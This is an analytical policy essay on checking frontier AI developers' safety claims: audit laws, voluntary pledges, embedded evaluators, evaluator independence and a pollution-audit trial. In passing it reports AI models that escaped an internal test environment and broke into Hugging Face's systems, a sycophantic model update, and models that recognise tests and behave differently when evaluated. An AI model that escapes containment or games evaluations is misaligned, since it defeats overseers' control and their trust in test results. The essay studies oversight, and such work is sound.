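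The Commerce Department also acted on much less proof than the regulators of cars and aircraft had. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. A quick, reversible withdrawal needs less proof than a slow, expensive one, so this isn't necessarily a criticism. Suppose a day without the model costs its users $20 million, and leaving a serious flaw open for a day would do $1 billion of damage on average. Switching the model off for the day is then worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is serious exceeds 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why an official might sensibly act on one credible report.

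The same reasoning makes a long suspension harder to defend. Each further day costs another $20 million, while investigators learn more about the flaw and can revise the 2% estimate. More than 100 security researchers also objected that the order was holding up work to protect computer systems (Cyber Security News, 2026). So a government might reasonably suspend a model for a few days on weak evidence, but it should have to publish stronger evidence to keep the model suspended for almost three weeks.

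Fast, unexplained orders may also discourage checking. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, warned that this one could make developers less open with the government. A developer that has seen a partner's report lead to the shutdown of a rival's best model within a day may hesitate to let partners look for flaws in its own. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know what the department can do if they don't share their models early. Officials may get more access because of that threat.

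### Use and trust afterwards

Businesses kept paying for Anthropic's products. In July, 43.5% of the US businesses in data from Ramp, a payments company, did so, up 1.1 percentage points from June, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the restrictions, but has since recovered. The quick recovery suggests that growth slowed because customers couldn't buy the product, since a loss of trust in Anthropic should have kept sales low after the product returned.

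Fable 5 itself did less well. Two months after its release, it made up 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic's models, and that share had stopped growing, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). Distrust could be one reason, since a business may hesitate to build on a model the government has already switched off once. But Fable 5 was also expensive, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 overtook it in business spending soon after launching in late July. Buyers who doubted Anthropic's honesty about safety would probably not have moved to another Anthropic model.

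OpenAI's accounts of the ChatGPT update include no figures on whether people used the product less afterwards. Many users may never have known that the model had changed twice within a week.

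## How laws and voluntary pledges treat a developer's own word

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o and when Anthropic released Fable 5, no American law required anyone outside the company to test the model first. Legislators had considered requiring outside checks several times, but in 2025 both California and New York passed laws that didn't require them. If they left the checks out because they trusted developers, claim 2, that trust lowers demand for checks, would be true of legislators.

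The table compares the main pledges, laws and bills by who must check a developer's safety claims. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its flaws.

| Measure | Who must check | What happens if no outsider does |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The developer, through "internal and external red-teaming" | Nothing |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | An auditor hired by the developer | The attorney general could have sued |
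| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | The developer, which reports "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | Nothing, if the developer reports it |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | The developer | Nothing |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators", with two exemptions | If an exemption applies, the developer can still release the model |
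| Presidential order, June 2026 | Government testers, if the developer agrees | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 | A third party, through "an independent audit of compliance" | A penalty of up to $1 million a day |

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included testing their models, sharing information about risks, protecting their models from theft and reporting publicly on safety. They were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

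Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Companies did poorly on several promises that would have let outsiders examine their work. They averaged 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave federal testers access to their models. They were also the only two companies whose red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments.

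Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The scores they list for individual companies imply 17%.

A company's score doesn't prove that it kept or broke its promise. A company could keep its promise and still score low, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also counted only the companies' own statements, not press reports or outside analysis, so the study mainly measures how well companies document their own conduct.

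The White House set up no way to monitor the voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. That illusion could reduce demand for checks, but the researchers didn't test whether the commitments reassured anyone.

### How California dropped its audit

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor to check that they complied with the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether people were using them in risky settings, and was not based on sufficient evidence.

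In his message, Newsom called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He didn't mention audits, but nothing in the message suggests that he trusted developers to check themselves. He was also worried about misplaced trust, since rules for only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended third-party assessment because "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". This is a reason to test models even when their developer deserves trust. OpenAI, for example, did not want to release a sycophantic model but failed to notice the fault.

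Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, based a narrower bill, SB 53, on the report. In July 2025 he agreed to add an annual outside audit starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. Staff compared self-assessment without independent oversight to letting students grade their own exams.

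The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge. A developer could therefore have passed by writing a clear but weak plan and following it.

Amendments on 5 September removed the audit requirement, seven weeks after the committee had added it. The September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this removal first among 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue at which the full rules apply from $100 million to $500 million.

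Another change, which attracted less attention, reduced what developers must disclose about outside assessors. The July text required a developer that used them to say how much access they had before release, whether they were independent and what limits it had placed on them. The final law requires large developers to report only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this requirement with the words "if any", so a developer can comply by reporting that there were none. If it reports that some were involved, readers can't tell whether they had the model for a day or for three months.

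SB 53 requires developers to publish their reports, and large developers must also follow their own safety plans. Developers that make materially false statements about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million, although that is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of information besides the company's own account.

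But the law exempts false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. If a model recognises a test and behaves well only during the test, the developer can unknowingly publish a misleading result without breaking the law. Punishing an honest mistake would be harsh, but without an outside check, nobody else has a duty to find it.

### The reasons people gave

If trust in developers was the reason the audit requirement failed, someone might have argued that responsible companies don't need an audit. The table sorts the arguments in the veto message, the legislative analyses, the final committee hearing and OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom.

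| Argument | Who made it | What it was used to support |
|---|---|---|
| Size is a poor guide to danger, and the evidence is thin | Newsom | Vetoing SB 1047 |
| Detailed safety plans cost too much time and money | Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group | Opposing SB 53 |
| Published reports expose business secrets and weaknesses | Chamber of Progress | Opposing SB 53 |
| Auditors are scarce and lack agreed standards | People commenting on the experts' draft report | Caution about outside evaluation |
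| Developers that sign the EU code or a federal testing agreement should count as compliant | OpenAI | Avoiding separate state rules |
| Vague rules could penalise developers who act responsibly | Chamber of Progress | Opposing SB 53 |
| Developers have already promised to take safety steps | Wiener | Passing SB 53 |

Only the last three come close to an argument from trust. The Chamber of Progress letter, excerpted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), says that the bill's rules are vague and burdensome and that the bill could drive "responsible companies" out of California. It doesn't claim that these companies need no checking, and the excerpt doesn't mention the audit.

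OpenAI's proposal would have let voluntary arrangements replace state requirements. But those arrangements can involve outside testing, so OpenAI was mainly asking California to defer to other authorities.

Senator Scott Wiener cited developers' existing promises when arguing for regulation. In the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he described SB 53 as "light touch" and said of the developers, "They've all made those commitments, which is great." He said the bill asked them to be transparent. His office also presented the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law.

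A witness from Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, was less trusting of the same promises. He told the committee that the bill would be the first law to hold companies accountable for them.

Voluntary pledges probably weakened the law most by limiting what legislators asked for. Wiener and the sponsors could defend SB 53 as modest because it required little that companies hadn't already promised, which made it harder to include a check that companies hadn't promised. Pledges can have this effect even if legislators don't believe that every company will keep them. Wang and colleagues had published their 53% average only a month before the hearing.

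The public record doesn't fully explain why the audit was dropped. Wiener listed many of the September changes at the hearing without mentioning the audit, and the industry witnesses mostly referred the committee to their letters. In November, according to the San Francisco Public Press, Wiener couldn't recall key details of the last-minute changes to the bill's whistleblower protections.

Bargaining explains the dropped audit better than a shortage of auditors, which is unconvincing because the audit wasn't due to start until 2030. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and the Encode witness said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Wiener needed Newsom's signature and may have given up the audit to get it.

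The lack of an explicit argument for trusting the companies is not strong evidence that trust played no part. Americans don't trust AI companies much, so a lobbyist would have little reason to tell legislators to take the companies' word, even if some legislators were privately inclined to. Records of the negotiations might show such an inclination. The public evidence gives only slight support to the idea that the audit was removed because legislators trusted the companies, and more support to the idea that they treated existing promises as a convenient starting point.

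### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. According to the California committee's July analysis, the bill required independent audits and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the analysis links to an earlier draft, so legislators may have dropped the audit requirement before the final vote.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The signed version sets maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million and doesn't require an outside audit. A later bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636*, would introduce accredited verifiers. It would let the state set how much access they get and bar their staff from taking jobs with frontier developers for a time after leaving.

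The European Union comes closer to requiring an outside check. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the act's obligations apply either way.

Signatories have to bring in independent external evaluators as well as doing their own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies:

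- The new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already met the code's conditions for a safe reference.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exemptions make some sense. Repeating every test on a nearly identical model would waste scarce experts' time, and a developer can't hire evaluators if there are none. But the developer itself judges whether the models are similar and how much the missing evaluation matters.

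Together, the exemptions could also let a developer release two successive models that no outsider has tested. The developer might find no evaluator for the first model, release it after its own assessment and then use it as the reference for the second.

The European Commission can ask for information, evaluate models itself and, under the act's timetable, impose fines from August 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that developers send their reports to regulators in Europe but publish them on their own websites in California. Publication lets more people read a developer's claims, but a regulator with access to the model is better able to check whether they are true.

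### Audits return in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the government to challenge state AI laws. An order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect in January. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that, as a result, companies racing to release products also decide whether those products are safe.

The June 2026 order moved towards federal testing, but developers can decline the testing. Their September 2026 pledges to embed outside evaluators were also voluntary.

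Legislators returned to compulsory audits. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which differs from the laws in California and New York mainly by requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require audits of large developers twice a year.

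The Illinois vote and the federal draft both came before the government restricted Fable 5, so that dispute can't explain why audits returned. A fall in trust isn't an obvious explanation either, since few Americans trusted the companies to begin with.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has two levels of checking. At one level, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Like California's abandoned audit, the annual audit would determine whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer would have to publish a redacted report, and skipping the audit for a year could cost it $365 million.

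Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a stricter check. A verification body licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether their safety measures were good enough, including for models they use only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad one.

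Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the verification in the June draft to a crash test and says that verifiers would have to examine the models themselves. The July bill is less definite, describing an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. Verifiers would propose their own methods when they apply for a licence, so the amount of model testing would depend on those methods and on the department's rules. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes such verification bodies, so it has an interest in presenting them as rigorous.

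Under both levels, the developer would choose who checks it. The bill bans financial ties between a developer and its annual auditor, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that finds too many problems may still lose the contract. Boeing's delegates faced stronger pressure of this kind because Boeing employed them.

The bill offsets some of the pressure on licensed verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Approving a careless developer would therefore put the verifier's whole business at risk, but only if someone discovered the carelessness.

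By mid-September 2026 the federal measures were still proposals. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) describes an unsettled argument in Congress and the states over third-party auditors. There is also little evidence of how well the existing laws work, and California's first annual summary of safety incidents isn't due until 2027.

### Whom do the developers' proposals serve?

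Some developers now ask for compulsory checks. Anthropic wants mandatory independent testing, backed by government power to block or recall dangerous models. OpenAI has published its own blueprint, but Fathom finds that it does the least to stop a dangerous release, because it would give the government only an advisory role.

The cost of an audit is unlikely to put smaller AI developers out of business, although it is natural to suspect that large developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A company at the lower spending threshold in the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI. If an audit costs $5 million a year, it adds 1.5% to that spending, compared with 0.15% for a company that spends ten times as much. Start-ups below the threshold pay nothing.

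The lobbying in California also casts doubt on the suspicion that regulation protects large companies. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reports that trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed SB 53. If regulation clearly protected large companies, more of them should have welcomed the bill.

Anthropic may have a more specific interest in compulsory testing, because a company known for caution gains from a test that it expects to pass and its rivals might fail. Anthropic also has some influence over the rules. The $100 million revenue threshold in the July version of SB 53 matched one that Anthropic had suggested, and the company endorsed the bill only after the audit requirement had been removed.

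The reply is that a test can be useful even if the company proposing it expects to benefit, as long as careful developers pass and careless ones fail. The company's motive matters less than the details, especially who writes the standards, who picks the tester and whether a failed test can stop a release.

Voluntary testing deserves more suspicion when companies that pass gain legal protection. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes SB 813, a California proposal that would give developers some immunity from lawsuits if they volunteered for outside testing and passed. The bill would add outside testing but weaken legal liability, and in Anthropic's own poll more Americans chose liability than independent watchdogs. Companies would have most reason to volunteer if the test were easy and the immunity broad.

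The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Anthropic's proposal for recall powers is compatible with its objection to the order on Fable 5. According to Fathom, Anthropic wants the government to be able to act when a third-party assessment finds an unacceptable risk, and the Commerce Department published no such assessment. Anthropic's response would be more revealing if an independent tester failed one of its models and published the reasons.

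## Outside evaluators of frontier models and what their findings change

Outside evaluators can give people something better to rely on than what a developer says about its own model, if they have enough access to find the model's faults and someone acts on their findings. At present, both conditions depend largely on the developer.

### Who tests the models and who lets them in

The American and British governments both run bodies that test AI models. The American body, CAISI, examines models that American developers agree to share, and it tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

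Private organisations do much of the remaining outside evaluation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do on their own and how well developers control them. Apollo Research looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

These evaluators usually send questions to a finished model over the internet shortly before its release. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about its safety claims, so part of METR's evidence was self-reported. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish. METR disclosed all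 this at the top of its post.

Developers control access to their models, so the amount of outside testing depends mainly on what they will allow. Public trust can affect it only indirectly, for instance if distrust would make a company embarrassed to refuse access.

Testing a finished model also misses what happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests escaped their restricted environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught this by testing the final version, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

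The proposed remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing access inside the company. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already have on-site inspections, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out. They describe two early trials of the idea:

- In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several unknown weaknesses, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.
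- In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave a good deal of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The work at Anthropic is decent evidence that evaluators embedded at a developer find things that outside testing can't, though the work at OpenAI shows that working on site doesn't guarantee access to what matters.

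### The pledges of September 2026

After details of the Hugging Face incident came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. As with the toy recalls of 2007, a public failure came before the new checks, so the checks could be a response to either lost trust or plain evidence of danger.

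Evaluators responded within a week. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions for credible embedding and treats embedding as an addition to other kinds of oversight, not a replacement. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence from embedding, but the conditions would also limit what those organisations could accept from developers.

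OpenAI then published its own terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they cover four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before evaluators disclose them. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

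On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Their jobs differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
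- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. Mowshowitz also says plainly that it falls short of what Altman promised. Comparing the pilot with the Forum's conditions shows where:

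| Condition in the open letter | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, subject to redactions. OpenAI must approve its staff. |
| Several organisations with different expertise | OpenAI chose four. |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with narrow redactions and direct contact with the board | Transluce can publish its terms and contact a board committee. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information. |
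| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce's summary of its terms mentions none. |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is not comparable. |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) explains that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will get the full findings, but the gap in public reporting is important because the Hugging Face incident involved internal models.

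Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects most to the limits on talking to staff. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't already approved. OpenAI replies in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

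The reply is fair but incomplete, and Transluce does expect broader access in early 2027. But the limits are more than an inconvenience, because an evaluator who can talk freely only to approved people may never meet an employee who knows about a bad test result. Boeing employees knew that a simulator test had gone badly, and investigators found no evidence that they told the FAA.

The length of the reviews is another weakness. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT and withdrew the update within a week, so a six-week review can be out of date soon after it ends. Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, which would solve this problem if the evaluators' access is good enough.

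Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. But a company can easily meet that deadline without showing its auditor very much.

Developers have real reasons to hesitate about embedding outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators may learn trade secrets and that a court may force them to disclose what they learned. While embedding is voluntary, a developer that takes part also runs risks that its less open rivals avoid.

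One protection they discuss is a clause that lets the developer withdraw before the findings are published. This could make the published reports misleading. If ten developers agree to a review, three do badly and all three withdraw, the public sees seven good reports and may conclude that the industry is doing well. Pfeuffer's experiments suggest that people wouldn't treat the three missing reports as a warning, since buyers rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middling label.

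### Do developers act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to answer this. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

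Most of these didn't call for a response from a particular company. The researchers kept the 211 findings that were unfavourable, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Using those frameworks was sensible because a company can't easily argue that the researchers invented the standard.

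Of the findings, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk. The researchers then checked whether companies had responded to each one with a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. Companies had done this for 25 of the 179 findings, leaving 154 (86%) without such a response.

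The study counts a developer as not having responded if it fixed a fault quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so the result doesn't prove that developers ignored 86% of the risks. If developers had fixed 60% of the 179 faults, or about 107, and publicly credited the evaluators for 25 of those fixes, the study would have produced the same result.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about fixes. Describing a fix can reveal the original weakness, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own staff missed the fault. The company may also have found the fault before the evaluator did. Some evaluators report problems privately, and if a developer fixes a problem before anyone publishes it, the finding may never enter the sample. The true share of faults that developers fixed is therefore probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies knows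 how much higher.

If a company says it deals with everything evaluators find, someone deciding whether to trust it can confirm this for only about one significant finding in seven. For the rest, they must take the company's word. Even a public response shows only that the company says it changed something, and the change might not work.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to check fixes. The company would document what it had done and why, and the outside verifier would then test again, including for new faults the fix might have caused. Each evaluation would also produce a public statement of its scope, result and limitations. A later version of the Belfer Center study could then count fixes that worked instead of fixes that companies chose to announce.

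Governments acted on the findings only slightly more often. Casper and colleagues found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211, or 19%, with binding action in only one case. West Virginia University's engineers also depended on regulators to act on their findings about Volkswagen's cars.

Developers seem to act faster after incidents than after ordinary evaluation reports. OpenAI said that after its models broke into Hugging Face it "temporarily slowed model development", at great cost. Anthropic built a new safeguard for Fable 5 within weeks of Amazon's report, but by then the government had restricted the model. Both companies had a strong reason to act that an ordinary evaluation report doesn't give them.

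Casper has argued publicly for stronger outside checks, so he isn't neutral. He is also an author of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and signed the Forum's letter. But the researchers published a clear definition of what counts as a response, and a developer that thinks the 86% figure is unfair could easily rebut it by listing the fixes it made.

### Has trust only moved to the evaluators?

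Few people can judge an evaluation themselves, so most who stop trusting developers will have to trust evaluators instead. This is an improvement only if evaluators report what they find.

How much a clean report should reassure a buyer depends on whether evaluators report everything they find. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and the evaluator detects 80% of serious faults. If the evaluator reports everything it detects, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%. If pressure or redactions keep half of the detected faults out of the report, a clean report lowers the chance only to 0.06 ÷ 0.96, or about 6.3%. The buyer who pays for a $20,000 test whenever the risk exceeds 2.5% should skip it in the first case and pay for it in the second, even though the two clean reports would look identical.

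The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities, to evaluation organisations. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and is very concerned about AI. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a similar charity paid the inspectors.

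In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The AEF-1 checklist has a question on whether anyone working on an evaluation also currently works for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left the developer or hope to join it. One evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Many scientific journals ask authors about interests going back several years.

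A developer's competitors can also have a stake in the result of an evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman also raises the problem of future access. An evaluator who expects a harsh report to end the relationship has a reason to soften it. This is the most serious of the criticisms because it applies even to an evaluator with no financial conflicts of interest or friends in the industry. Transluce, for example, will write up its pilot while the details of its next, larger assessment at OpenAI are still unsettled, which gives it this incentive even if OpenAI makes no threat.

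The evaluators' main answer is disclosure. After the first post, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own published disclosures, so disclosure did at least make them public. Transluce says it will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

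Other proposals would reduce the conflicts themselves. The Forum's letter calls for funding that continues even when findings are unflattering, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor of the developer they assessed. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A blanket ban on hiring from developers would go too far, because few people who haven't worked at a frontier developer understand how one works.

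Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but doesn't show that they have changed a finding. They could bias findings in either direction. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic may go easy on it, but a charity that fears AI could end humanity may prefer alarming results. Evaluators have also published findings unfavourable to developers, such as the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. However, a few critical reports don't show what evaluators left out of the others, which someone could find out only by repeating their measurements.

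### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where some factories must have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories normally choose and pay the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. They left 240 under the usual arrangement and changed four things for the other 233:

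- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles such as soot, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. The regulator learned very little from the outside reports it received on every factory.

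The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The false reports therefore resulted more from how factories hired and paid auditors than from a few dishonest people.

Pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. So honest reports led factories to change their behaviour, and outside evaluation of AI is supposed to have the same effect on developers.

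The trial supports Bak-Coleman's concern about how developers choose evaluators and grant them access, but it doesn't show that AI evaluators misreport as often as Gujarat's auditors did. Those auditors competed on price in a market where false reports were normal, whereas many AI evaluators work for non-profits, care about the risks and have reputations that depend on their honesty. A developer may also want an honest evaluation, since it suffers the consequences of faults in its own model.

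Because the researchers changed every part of the arrangement at once, the results don't show how much each change contributed. Transluce's refusal to accept payment resembles one of those changes, but OpenAI still chose Transluce and controls its access. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also choose their own auditors. The trial is a good reason for Congress to reconsider that. A public body could, for example, choose evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a charge on developers.

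Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for AI than for factories. Few organisations are qualified, and they specialise in different things. METR needed specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems to find one of the weaknesses in them, and a new evaluator each year would have to build that knowledge from scratch. Developers would also have to let in people they hadn't chosen, although a public body could vet them for security.

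Repeat measurements would be easier to adopt. CAISI or AISI could rerun a random sample of a private evaluator's tests and publish any differences. Even a small chance of a repeat would give evaluators a reason to be careful. However, two competent teams can disagree about whether a model tried to deceive someone, while measurements of the same chimney should be similar whoever takes them. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be hard for the same reason, because often nobody knows the right answer.

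Factories in Gujarat also had more reason to care about the reports, because the regulator could order them to close. AI developers have had much less to fear, since 211 findings have led to one binding action. Better evaluators alone might therefore produce more honest reports without making models any safer.

### Models that suspect a test

Even an honest evaluator with good access can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour, just as an employee who suspects that a caller is a mystery shopper may still give the usual service. When it does, a good test result may be weak evidence of the model's ordinary behaviour if the model rarely suspects a test during real tasks. If it suspects one just as often during real tasks, suspicion can't explain much of any difference between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary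 use.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this occurred in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the company's newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know how far to discount the company's favourable results.

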